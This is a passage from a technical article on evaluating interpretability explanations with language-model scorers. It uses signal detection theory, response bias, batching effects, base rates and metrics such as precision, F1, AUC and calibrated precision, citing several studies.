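If the dogs have the highest ratings, counting only 4 as yes removes all 20 false alarms without losing any hits. This could happen if the other animals are insects and corals, which a scorer may find less typical of "animals". The explanation's breadth then has the same effect as bias, and a stricter threshold corrects it.

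If the scorer rates passages about all animals alike, any threshold that excludes the cat passages also excludes the dog passages. The over-broad explanation then reduces sensitivity, because it leaves out the one fact that would have separated them. A stricter threshold does harm when passages about other animals rank above the dog passages, as they might if they describe a day at the zoo and the dog passages only mention a dog in passing. Real passages will be a mixture, so a threshold can usually repair only part of the damage from an over-broad explanation.

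Broadening an explanation adds pure bias only if it makes every passage look like a better match by the same amount. Both distributions of evidence then move up together, so the distance *d′* between them stays the same, and the answers change just as they would if the scorer had lowered its criterion. Adding "and related topics" to "dogs" might come close to this.

### Dividing the bias between scorer and explanation

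*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes the equal-variance model in a form that is easy to extend. In a memory experiment, the chance of a yes is Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) for an old item and Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*) for a new one. Put activating passages in place of old items, and let *y* be 1 for an activating passage and 0 for a non-activating one. Both equations then become *z*(P(yes)) = *d′*(*y* − ½) − *c*. The extension splits *c* into a part for the scorer and a part for the explanation:

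*z*(P(yes)) = *d′*(*y* − ½) − (*c*_scorer + *b*_explanation).

A negative *c*_scorer means the scorer leans toward yes whatever the explanation, while a negative *b*_explanation means the explanation makes any scorer say yes more often. The sensitivity *d′* can differ for each pair of scorer and explanation. If an explanation is too broad in a way that changing the threshold can't correct, this lowers *d′* but doesn't change *b*_explanation.

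Testing one scorer with one explanation gives only the sum of the two parts. To separate them, a researcher needs every scorer to judge the same passages with every explanation. Here are invented results for two scorers and two explanations of the dog feature.

| | "Animals" | "Dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | hit rate 0.95, false-alarm rate 0.50, *c* = −0.8 | hit rate 0.92, false-alarm rate 0.16, *c* = −0.2 |
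| Scorer 2 | hit rate 0.79, false-alarm rate 0.21, *c* = 0.0 | hit rate 0.73, false-alarm rate 0.04, *c* = +0.6 |

With either explanation, Scorer 1's criterion is 0.8 lower than Scorer 2's. With either scorer, "animals" lowers the criterion by 0.6 compared with "dogs". It also lowers *d′* from 2.4 to 1.6, which a new threshold can't correct. Without crossing scorers and explanations, someone could reach the opposite conclusion about which explanation invites too many yes answers. Testing "dogs" only with Scorer 1 and "animals" only with Scorer 2 would give *c* = −0.2 for "dogs" and 0.0 for "animals", so "dogs" would seem to be at fault.

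Existing comparisons of explanations rarely cross scorers in this way. For example, van der Ben and colleagues varied the explainer and the wording of the explanations but used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout to isolate the explainer's effect. This works within their experiment because a fixed scorer adds the same *c*_scorer to everything. Rewording the explanations mattered little for detection. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores lies between features, was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other. But with only one scorer, they could not test whether a different one would have favoured the same explanations.

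### What the crossed design cannot identify

Crossing scorers with explanations shows only how the scorers differ from each other and how the explanations differ from each other. If we add 0.5 to both scorers' values and subtract 0.5 from both explanations' values, every predicted rate stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the scorers all say yes too readily or the explanations are all too broad. A researcher has to set the zero by convention, for example by making the explanations' values average zero.

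The explanations must also describe the same feature. If each one describes a different feature, *b* includes the effects of whatever is peculiar to that feature's passages, and an explanation may look broad only because its feature is easily confused with similar ones.

Scorers may also interpret an explanation in the same way. If every scorer takes "animals" to include cartoon characters and sports mascots, the statistical model attributes the resulting false alarms to the explanation. That may be fair, because an explanation's precision depends on how readers interpret it. But if the scorers are all similar language models, they may share a mistake that a human reader might not make.

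The formula also assumes that a scorer's bias is the same for all explanations and passages. With two scorers and two explanations, the only check on this is whether the gap between the scorers is the same for both explanations. Stored results suggest that a scorer's bias can vary between passages. Chen examined fuzzing runs in which most activating examples had a mark on the middle token. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating examples without that mark 24 percentage points less often than others from the same run. For Llama 3.1 70B the gap was 4 points, which could be chance. If Gemini's gap arose only because examples without a middle mark are harder to judge, Llama would probably have struggled with them too. A single value of *c*_scorer can't describe a bias that depends on which tokens are marked, as Gemini's seems to.

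The assumption of equal widths is probably the least safe, because without it *d′* depends on the threshold. With *s* defined as before, let *m* be the distance between the means and *k* the threshold, both in standard deviations of the non-activating passages. Then *z*(*F*) = −*k* and *z*(*H*) = *s*(*m* − *k*), so

*d′* = *sm* + (1 − *s*)*k*.

With *s* = 0.6 and *m* = 2, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 raises *d′* from 1.4 to 1.8, even though the scorer tells the passages apart equally well at both thresholds. In a crossed experiment, the stricter scorer would therefore seem more sensitive. With ratings, we can estimate *s* and correct for this.

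### Shuffled explanations as a gauge of habit

A shuffled explanation, taken from another feature, can show how biased a scorer is toward yes. Suppose a scorer given the explanation "animals" says yes to 30% of the non-activating passages. The researcher then gives it the same passages with shuffled explanations such as "months of the year" and "legal terms". If it still says yes to 28%, the fault lies almost entirely with the scorer. If it says yes to only 2%, the explanation causes most of the false alarms.

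On the *z* scale, the explanation's contribution to the false-alarm rate is *z*(*F*) with the real explanation minus *z*(*F*) with shuffled ones. This is −0.52 − (−0.58) = 0.06 if the shuffled rate is 28%, and −0.52 − (−2.05) = 1.53 if it is 2%. The real explanation should also raise the hit rate. If the scorer says yes to 95% of the dog passages with "animals" and to 2% with shuffled explanations, the rise on activating passages is 1.64 − (−2.05) = 3.69. The sensitivity added by the explanation is the difference between the two rises, 3.69 − 1.53 = 2.16.

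The shuffled rate measures *k*, the distance of the threshold from the evidence that unrelated text provides. Putting this rate straight into the formula for *c* would be a mistake. With *d′* = 0, a yes rate of 2% gives *c* = +2.05, which looks like a strong bias toward no, but no is the right answer because nearly every passage fails to match a shuffled explanation. The rate is most useful for comparing scorers with each other, or for comparing a scorer's answers with and without the real explanation.

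The control needs more than one shuffled explanation, because some are so vague that they match almost anything and others fit a few passages by luck. Using each explanation in the set once as a shuffled one averages over these accidents and makes the shuffled explanations typically as broad as the real ones. If the scorer still says yes more often to activating than to non-activating passages when the explanations are shuffled, the test itself is flawed, because something other than the explanation is revealing which passages are activating.

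Chen used shuffled explanations as a control on simulation scores. Across 49 features, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, had a mean correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B had 0.194 and 0.019. Both scorers used the explanations, but these results don't measure their tendency to say yes, because correlation, like AUC, stays the same if the simulator adds a constant to every prediction. To measure that tendency, a researcher has to keep the yes rates.

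### Do language models have a criterion?

All of this assumes that a language model has something like a criterion, and that the criterion can move while sensitivity stays the same. Several studies from 2026 tested this assumption on tasks other than scoring explanations: deciding when to use a tool, answering trivia, recognising AI-written text, grading comments and answers, and screening research papers. Criteria probably move in similar ways in detection tests, since most of these tasks also ask a model to put a short text into one of two categories, but the studies' numbers should not be applied to those tests.

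The largest comparison covers 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is a wise choice in some situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule gives each question an evidence score from −3 to +3, according to how much closer the tool would bring things to normal, and yes is correct whenever the score is above zero. For each model, they fitted

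P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(Δ*U* − *τ*))),

where Δ*U* is the evidence score. The slope *a* measures sensitivity, and *τ*, the score at which the curve crosses one half, measures the criterion. Of the 21 models whose criterion the data pinned down well, 18 were conservative. A conservative scorer would produce low hit rates in a detection test even with good explanations.

Two models can also reach nearly the same accuracy while making opposite errors. On an outside benchmark about when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. The Gemma model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

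Some of the questions come in pairs, like the dog and cat passages. Each pair shows one tool in a situation where it helps and in another where it does harm. A model that ignores the situation gives both questions the same log-odds of yes (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of yes and no). A merely permissive model may say yes to both but still gives higher log-odds to the question where the tool helps. When both models answer yes to both questions, only the log-odds show whether a stricter threshold could separate the two questions.

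A scorer's response bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Across 18 models, Dong and colleagues' *τ* was almost unrelated to the criterion on three of four outside benchmarks. The correlation with the fourth was 0.51, but it depended on three models. Sensitivity transferred better and predicted *d′* on three of the four. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so updating a scorer could reverse its bias. Researchers therefore need to measure a scorer's bias in the detection test itself, with the same prompt and model version.

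### A preference for the word "no"

A model may answer no because its threshold for evidence is high or because it is biased towards the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated the two for 16 models by reversing the question, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" meant that using the tool was a good idea. A bias towards the word raises the measured criterion in the original wording and lowers it in the reversed one. Half the sum of the two criteria is therefore the evidence threshold, and half their difference is the word bias.

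Four of the models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, had a preference of +3 to +4 and an evidence threshold within one unit of zero, so they were conservative mostly in their choice of word. The other twelve were still conservative after the correction.

The same trick should work for explanations if the scorer is asked whether a passage fails to match the explanation. This requires the scorer to handle negation properly, which is not guaranteed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports that several base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) were poor at judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, even though a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal states.

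Dong and colleagues also found that the models responded to the sign of the evidence and hardly at all to its size, which bears on the choice between yes-or-no answers and ratings. None said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. This may be partly because the questions convey size only through words like "slightly" and general knowledge of the tools. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the share of yes answers tracks how well a passage fits an explanation.

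### Moving the criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a language model's criterion can move without a change in its sensitivity. They added a fixed direction to a model's internal activity that made it more likely to answer yes, then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the result. For Qwen3-8B, this moved *τ* from +2.33 to −2.11 on questions outside the training set, while the slope went from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the margin of error. For all four models they trained this way, the AUC calculated from answer probabilities stayed within 0.02 of its original value on five outside benchmarks.

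Unlike AUC, balanced accuracy did not behave as a criterion-free measure should. On the three benchmarks where at least one of the two Qwen models started out conservative, it rose by as much as five points. Where models started out permissive, it mostly fell or stayed within its error, and in one case it dropped by about ten points. Much of the shift on the tool questions was a stronger preference for the word "yes", since the shift changed sign when the researchers reversed the question.

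Raising the temperature is a much less clean way to move the criterion, because it also raised AUC in Cacioli's trivia experiment. The experiment covered 168,000 answers from three models at seven temperatures. The preregistered prediction was that *c* would move while AUC stayed within 0.016. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, *c* moved from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4, but AUC went far beyond that limit. Cacioli's explanation is that a higher temperature changes the answer a model writes, and therefore also changes the evidence, which was the probability of that answer.

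This problem shouldn't affect detection tests, because the passage stays the same at every temperature. If the scorer answers with a single word and its log-odds of yes are *L*, then at temperature *T* it says yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*L*/*T*)). Dividing every *L* by *T* preserves the order of the passages and the point where yes and no are equally likely. A higher temperature only makes the sampled answers noisier. The problem could return if the scorer writes out its reasoning first, since the temperature then affects the reasoning.

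The unequal widths that Cacioli found are more worrying for the crossed model. If detection scorers also have unequal widths, differences in their criteria will affect *d′* as described above.

### Telling the scorer how common the feature is

An observer who knows that most items are signals should say yes more readily. Laubrock tested whether language models do this, using German texts that a human or an AI had written. Some prompts stated that about 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI, others 50% or 80%. The test included six base models and their post-trained versions, with intermediate stages of training for some.

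Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved *c* toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. It could not move in the other 24 because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share. Across all 72, the average size of the change in *c* was 1.19. The change in *d′* averaged 0.14 with no consistent direction, though it was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a clear test, *c* shifted reliably in all 14 and *d′* in three. So the theory's central assumption held approximately.

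When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer would raise its log-odds by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8), or 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and by very different amounts for different texts. Their shifts are larger partly because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. Even so, a researcher who tells a scorer that half the passages activate the feature cannot count on it to adjust by the right amount.

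Even swapping the order of the two answer options changed *c* by 0.78 on average. One base model called 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on the combination of model and prompt. In the crossed model, "scorer" should therefore mean a language model with a particular prompt, and each scorer should use the same prompt for every explanation.

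Some of Laubrock's models ranked the texts the wrong way round. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a *d′* of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so it rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Bias shifts the preference for all texts alike, so it cannot reverse their order. Likewise, for the dog feature, if passages about other animals consistently get more evidence than passages about dogs, the scorer's criterion isn't the cause.

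*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from stating the base rate. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini decided which of 6,642 papers belonged in five literature reviews, where the true share of relevant papers ranged from 2.9% to 53%. When the models judged papers one at a time, stating the true share changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

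The two results are compatible. Laubrock compared stated shares of 20% and 80% on a task where most models could hardly tell which answer was right, so there was little other evidence to offset the stated share. Hida and colleagues compared stating the true share with stating none, on a screening task where the models had explicit criteria for inclusion. Scoring a clear explanation is probably closer to the screening task, while scoring a vague one may be closer to Laubrock's. If so, a stated base rate would affect vague explanations more than clear ones, and the scorer's tendency to say yes would no longer be the same for every explanation.

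### The other passages in the prompt

Researchers often put several passages into one prompt to save money. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, showed their scorer five at a time. Grouping passages is harmless only if the scorer's answer for one passage doesn't depend on the others.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested that assumption with 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging whether social-media comments were harmful, grading students' short answers and rating reviews from one to five stars. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged the items alone and in random batches of 25. Sorting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on comments and student answers, while trivial changes, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Yet the AUC in batches differed from the AUC for single items by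 only −0.033 to +0.010. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

These figures look contradictory, but a threshold model explains them. Suppose that the batch accounts for a share *D* of the variance in the evidence, and that the threshold is at the median. The share of decisions that differ between two batches is then

arccos(1 − *D*)/π,

which for small *D* grows with the square root of *D*. If *D* is 1%, 4.5% of the decisions change, and if *D* is 10%, 14.4% do. AUC falls only in proportion to *D* itself. Small disturbances to the evidence therefore change many answers near the threshold and barely affect the ranking. On the star ratings, where few reviews were ambiguous, new batches changed just 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions.

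Batching also shifted the criterion. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them individually and 31% in batches. Granite dropped from 59% to 43%, while GLM-4 stayed at 48%. A majority vote over fifteen random batches still disagreed with the single-item decision on 8.4% to 17.8% of the items, so repeated batching doesn't recover a model's single-item answers. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Batching matters more for detection tests than the stable AUC suggests, because a feature's score often depends on very few passages. With 4 activating passages, one changed answer moves the hit rate by 25 percentage points.

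Hida and colleagues found that batches of 20 changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions. In the four reviews where at most 17.4% of the papers were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the review where 53% were relevant, it lowered the share by 25.3 points. Llama may have been drifting toward a middling proportion of yes answers within each batch, although only one review had roughly equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant papers, and GPT-5-mini showed the pattern less clearly.

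### How people respond to rare targets

People, including radiologists and airport baggage screeners, tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, students who knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells missed 51.1% of those cells. Majority votes made this worse. If each person is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Several language models with the same bias could fail in the same way, so a vote among scorers does not correct a bias they share.

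Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Among the images that came with feedback, the researchers set the share at either 20% or 50%. When it was 20%, individual participants missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the others. Feedback with a 50% share reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, as a more liberal criterion would.

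Half of the participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers recalibrated these with

ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *β*,

where *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one. As long as *α* is positive, this leaves the order of the images unchanged, so it can only repair a misplaced threshold or a distorted scale. With 20% feedback, pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Pooled probabilities, recalibrated for each person and again for the group, missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. Recalibrating each person alone had the opposite effect and raised individual misses to almost 60%. A likely reason is that honest probabilities for a rare target seldom exceed one half, so a calibrated observer with a threshold of one half will often say no.

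A language model that starts each prompt afresh can't learn from earlier prompts that a feature is rare, so it can only infer this from what the prompt states or from the other passages in it. It may also respond to rarity differently from people. Llama included more papers in batches when relevant papers were rare, whereas people say yes less often to rare targets. When a scorer sees several passages at once, the mix of activating and non-activating passages may therefore change the hit and false-alarm rates themselves, and the direction of the change has to be measured for each scorer.

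## How should the base rate of a feature enter its score?

Positive results from the same medical test can be usually right in one group of people and usually wrong in another. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, gives the example of a test with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Among 1,000 people of whom half have the disease, 450 sick people and 100 healthy ones test positive, so 82% of the positive results are right. Among 1,000 people of whom 5% have the disease, 45 sick people and 190 healthy ones test positive, so only 19% are right. The hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both groups, but the second group has fewer sick people and more healthy people who can test positive by mistake.

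Even professionals overlook base rates. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a survey of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Only 14 of them correctly answered that someone who tests positive has a 2% chance of having the disease.

A detection test has the same structure, with passages in place of patients and a yes from the scorer in place of a positive result. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of text, so a typical feature is even rarer than the disease in the survey.

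### Bayes' rule for precision

Suppose a feature is active on a share π of passages. Hits then make up a share π*H* of all passages, and false alarms make up (1 − π)*F*. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of yes answers:

precision = π*H* / [π*H* + (1 − π)*F*].

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use in the form of odds. Dividing the right yes answers by the wrong ones gives

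precision/(1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × *H*/*F*.

The first factor is the odds, before the scorer answers, that the feature is active. The second, *H*/*F*, is the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the scorer is to say yes on an activating passage than on a non-activating one. For the medical test it is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. When half the people are sick, a positive result raises the odds of disease from 1 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. When 5% are sick, it raises them from 1/19 to 4.5/19, a probability of 19%. For a no answer, the second factor is the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*).

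### Why frequent features look better explained

Suppose two features have equally good explanations. With either explanation, the scorer has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, but one feature is active on 20% of passages and the other on 0.1%. The table shows the scorer's results on 100,000 passages of natural text.

| | Active on 20% of passages | Active on 0.1% of passages |
|---|---|---|
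| Activating passages | 20,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 18,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.018 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.035 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy of always saying no | 0.800 | 0.999 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, 2 × precision × *H*/(precision + *H*). (The F in its name has nothing to do with the false-alarm rate *F*.) Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes a family of such scores in terms of the two rates and the ratio of positive to negative cases. For F1 the result is

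F1 = 2*H* / [1 + *H* + *F*(1 − π)/π].

For the frequent feature, (1 − π)/π is 4, and for the rare one it is 999. The same false-alarm rate therefore counts about 250 times as heavily against the rare feature. Ranking explanations by F1 on natural text will put those of frequent features near the top, even if the explainer did equally well on all features. For the same reason, an autoencoder with rarer features would look less interpretable than one with more common ones.

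For the rare feature to reach a precision of 0.82 at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 5,000. That is a very high standard, but the low precision is correct. If someone searched natural text for passages that fit the rare feature's explanation, 98% of the passages they found would not activate it.

Plain accuracy on natural text errs in the opposite direction. On the rare feature, always saying no is 99.9% accurate and beats a scorer that finds 90% of the activating passages. The difference in accuracy between the scorer and always saying no is

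π*H* − (1 − π)*F*,

which is the share of hits minus the share of false alarms. A scorer therefore beats "always no" only if more than half of its yes answers are right. Accuracy even comes out slightly higher for the rare feature than for the frequent one. As *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains, accuracy falls with rising prevalence whenever the hit rate is lower than the share of negatives correctly rejected. Here those figures are 90% and 95%, so accuracy approaches 95% as the feature becomes rarer.

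### Which measures depend on the base rate

In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) proposed *J* = *H* − *F* as an objective index for rating medical tests and for deciding whether two of them really differ. Balanced accuracy is *J* rescaled to (1 + *J*)/2. The diagnostic odds ratio is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one, and it appears as *α*² in Macmillan and Creelman's formula for *A′*.

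None of these measures changes with the mix of passages, because they use only *H* and *F*. Measures that do change include precision, F1 and intersection over union, which is common in work on vision models, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Intersection over union divides the number of hits by the number of passages that activate the feature, receive a yes, or both.

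| Measure | Formula | Value for guessing | Changes with base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's *J* | *H* − *F* | 0 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | (1 + *H* − *F*)/2 | 0.5 | No |
| Positive likelihood ratio | *H*/*F* | 1 | No |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*) | 1 | No |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | *H*(1 − *F*)/[*F*(1 − *H*)] | 1 | No |
| AUC | area under *H* plotted against *F* | 0.5 | No |
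| Precision | π*H*/[π*H* + (1 − π)*F*] | π | Yes |
| F1 | 2*H*/[1 + *H* + *F*(1 − π)/π] | up to 2π/(1 + π) | Yes |
| Intersection over union | *H*/[1 + *F*(1 − π)/π] | up to π | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | area under precision plotted against *H* | about π | Yes |

Guessing here means saying yes equally often to passages where a feature is active and passages where it isn't. A guesser's F1 and intersection over union depend on how often they say yes, and both are highest if they always do. Always saying yes gives an F1 of 0.33 for the feature active on 20% of passages, so 0.30 is slightly worse. For the feature active on 0.1%, 0.30 is 150 times the score from always saying yes. Without the base rate, readers can't tell whether an F1 of 0.30 is better or worse than always saying yes.

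A measure can be independent of the base rate and still depend on the criterion. Explanations A (hit rate 0.95, false-alarm rate 0.40) and B (0.60 and 0.05) from the earlier example have the same *d′*, the same *J* and the same diagnostic odds ratio, 28.5, but the positive likelihood ratio is 2.4 for A and 12 for B. On a rare feature, B's precision would be about five times A's, only because the scorer was more conservative with B. Scoring rare features by precision therefore reintroduces response bias. The diagnostic odds ratio depends less on the criterion, but it still varies. With *d′* still at 1.90 and a neutral criterion, it would be about 24.

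### AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve?

A precision-recall curve shows how precision changes with the hit rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. It contains the same points as the ROC curve, converted by Bayes' rule. Researchers disagree about whether to use the area under the precision-recall curve or the area under the ROC curve when the positive class is rare.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for precision in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In one of their simulations, a classifier has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it makes 500 hits and 160 false alarms, so its precision is 76%. With 10,000 negatives, it makes 1,600 false alarms and its precision drops to 24%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that curve could easily think the classifier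 is reliable in both.

They also object that AUC can hide differences at the top of a ranking. Two of their simulated classifiers have an AUC of 0.8, but one places more of the positives among its highest scores and so has a larger precision-recall area. They found the same problem in real data when they compared programs that search for microRNA genes. On a test set with 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106. Both areas are small but well above the chance level of 0.008.

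On another test set, where 7% of the candidates were true genes, MiRFinder's precision-recall area was 0.945. The lower base rate does not explain the whole drop from there to 0.106, because the AUC also fell, from 0.992. The negatives also changed from shuffled gene sequences to real stretches of the genome that another program had picked out as likely functional RNA, which are harder to reject.

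McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is generally better than AUC for comparing models when positives are rare. They show that the two areas weight mistakes differently. Both can be computed by setting the criterion to just include each positive in turn. AUC is one minus the average false-alarm rate at those criteria. The precision-recall area is one minus the average share of yes answers that are wrong, and that share is proportional to the false-alarm rate divided by how often the model says yes. A model seldom says yes at a strict criterion, so the precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

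An invented ranking of ten passages shows the effect. The second and last passages activate the feature, and the other eight do not. The AUC is 7/16, or 0.44. Swapping the first two passages corrects one mistake, and swapping the last two corrects another. Either swap alone raises the AUC to 0.50. The precision-recall area, calculated as the average precision at the two activating passages, is 0.35 before any swap. Swapping the first two raises it to 0.60, but swapping the last two raises it only to 0.36.

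Whether this weighting is desirable depends on the purpose, and McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity alone is not enough to decide. They recommend AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, or when misses do the most harm, as in early screening for cancer. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives waste resources and only the top candidates matter, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeated the general claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only works that do not make it.

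A single ranking can contain groups with very different base rates. If the model's scores for the group with rarer positives are well calibrated, the single correction that raises the precision-recall area most will almost always be in the other group. McDermott and colleagues simulated this with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. When they used precision-recall area to choose repeatedly among random changes to the ranking, the AUC improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. When they used overall AUC to choose, it improved in both. On four real datasets the effect was milder, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates.

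For explanations, the equivalent mistake would be to pool passages from many features into one ranking and then choose an explainer by its precision-recall area. This would probably favour explainers that do well on frequent features. Calculating the area separately for each feature avoids this, but the areas still have different chance levels, so averaging them gives frequent features more influence. AUC avoids both problems, but it failed one of two basic checks that Oikarinen and colleagues applied to measures for scoring explanations, while F1, intersection over union and the precision-recall area passed both.

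### Precision at one reference base rate

There is a way to keep precision without letting each feature's base rate decide the result. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, calculate the precision that a classifier would have if the positive class had some fixed share π₀. In terms of the two rates, the formula is

calibrated precision = *H* / [*H* + *F*(1 − π₀)/π₀].

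Calibrated precision is Bayes' rule with a reference base rate, π₀, in place of the feature's own base rate, π. Using it in F1 or the precision-recall curve calibrates those measures too. The two features in the table above then get the same score as each other at any given π₀. Their precision is 0.95 if π₀ is 50%, 0.67 if it is 10%, 0.15 if it is 1% and 0.018 if it is 0.1%.

Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit-card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. Without repeated sampling, it gave nearly the same values as an older method that removes transactions at random until the mix matches the reference and averages the results over many runs. Williams tested the conversion by using a classifier's results on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict its precision-recall curve with only 500 positives. The predicted curve closely matched the real one. Researchers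 can therefore run a detection test with any convenient mix of passages and calculate precision for a different mix afterwards, provided the passages of each kind are representative.

Someone still has to choose the reference base rate, π₀, and the choice can change which explanation scores higher. At a π₀ of 50%, the calibrated F1 is 0.81 for explanation A and 0.73 for B. At 10%, it is 0.34 for A and 0.59 for B. The ranking reverses at about 35%. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives the formula for a "skew-insensitive" F1, 2*H*/(*H* + *F* + 1). This is the calibrated F1 with π₀ set to 50%, so it is insensitive to the real base rate only because it assumes a balanced one.

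Siblini and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real datasets. Where fewer than 1% of cases were positive, the calibrated measures with π₀ at one half produced model rankings closer to AUC's than to those of the original precision-based measures. They advise choosing a reference close to the real base rate, such as the average across the groups being compared, or the lowest rate expected in use to prepare for the worst case. For a set of features, the median base rate would be a reasonable choice.

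A realistic reference for rare features makes the score very noisy. Suppose the test has 20 non-activating passages, the hit rate is 0.90 and π₀ is 0.1%. The calibrated precision is 1 with no false alarms and 0.018 with one, so the score depends almost entirely on a single answer. If a scorer makes no false alarms on *n* non-activating passages, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. To show that precision is above one half at this reference, a researcher would need more than 3,300 non-activating passages with no false alarms.

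Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used calibrated F1 to label autoencoder features without a language model. They treated each feature as a detector of the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature detected a tag if it was active on more than a set share of a post's tokens, and they chose the share that gave the highest calibrated F1. A π₀ of one half worked badly, and they settled on 0.001 after several rounds of adjustment.

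Jørgensen and Hansen's explanation is that users often leave out tags for secondary topics. A post tagged "PhD" may mention Europe in passing, so a working Europe feature will seem to raise a false alarm. A low π₀ penalises false alarms heavily and so favours a strict threshold, which picks out posts that are mostly about the topic. Here π₀ served as a weight on false alarms, so its value of 1 in 1,000 did not have to match the actual share of posts about Europe. Jørgensen and Hansen also excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts, because their simulations showed that calibrated F1 varies a lot when there are few positives. Calibration removes the effect of the base rate on the expected score, but scores for rare classes are still noisier when the test contains fewer examples of them.

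### The argument for balanced accuracy

Researchers who use language models as judges face a similar choice. They might have a judge label the answers of several chatbots as safe or unsafe, and then compare how often each chatbot gives unsafe ones. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, ask which measure best identifies a judge for this task. If a share *x* of a chatbot's answers is truly unsafe, the judge will label a share

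*y* = *H*x + *F*(1 − *x*)

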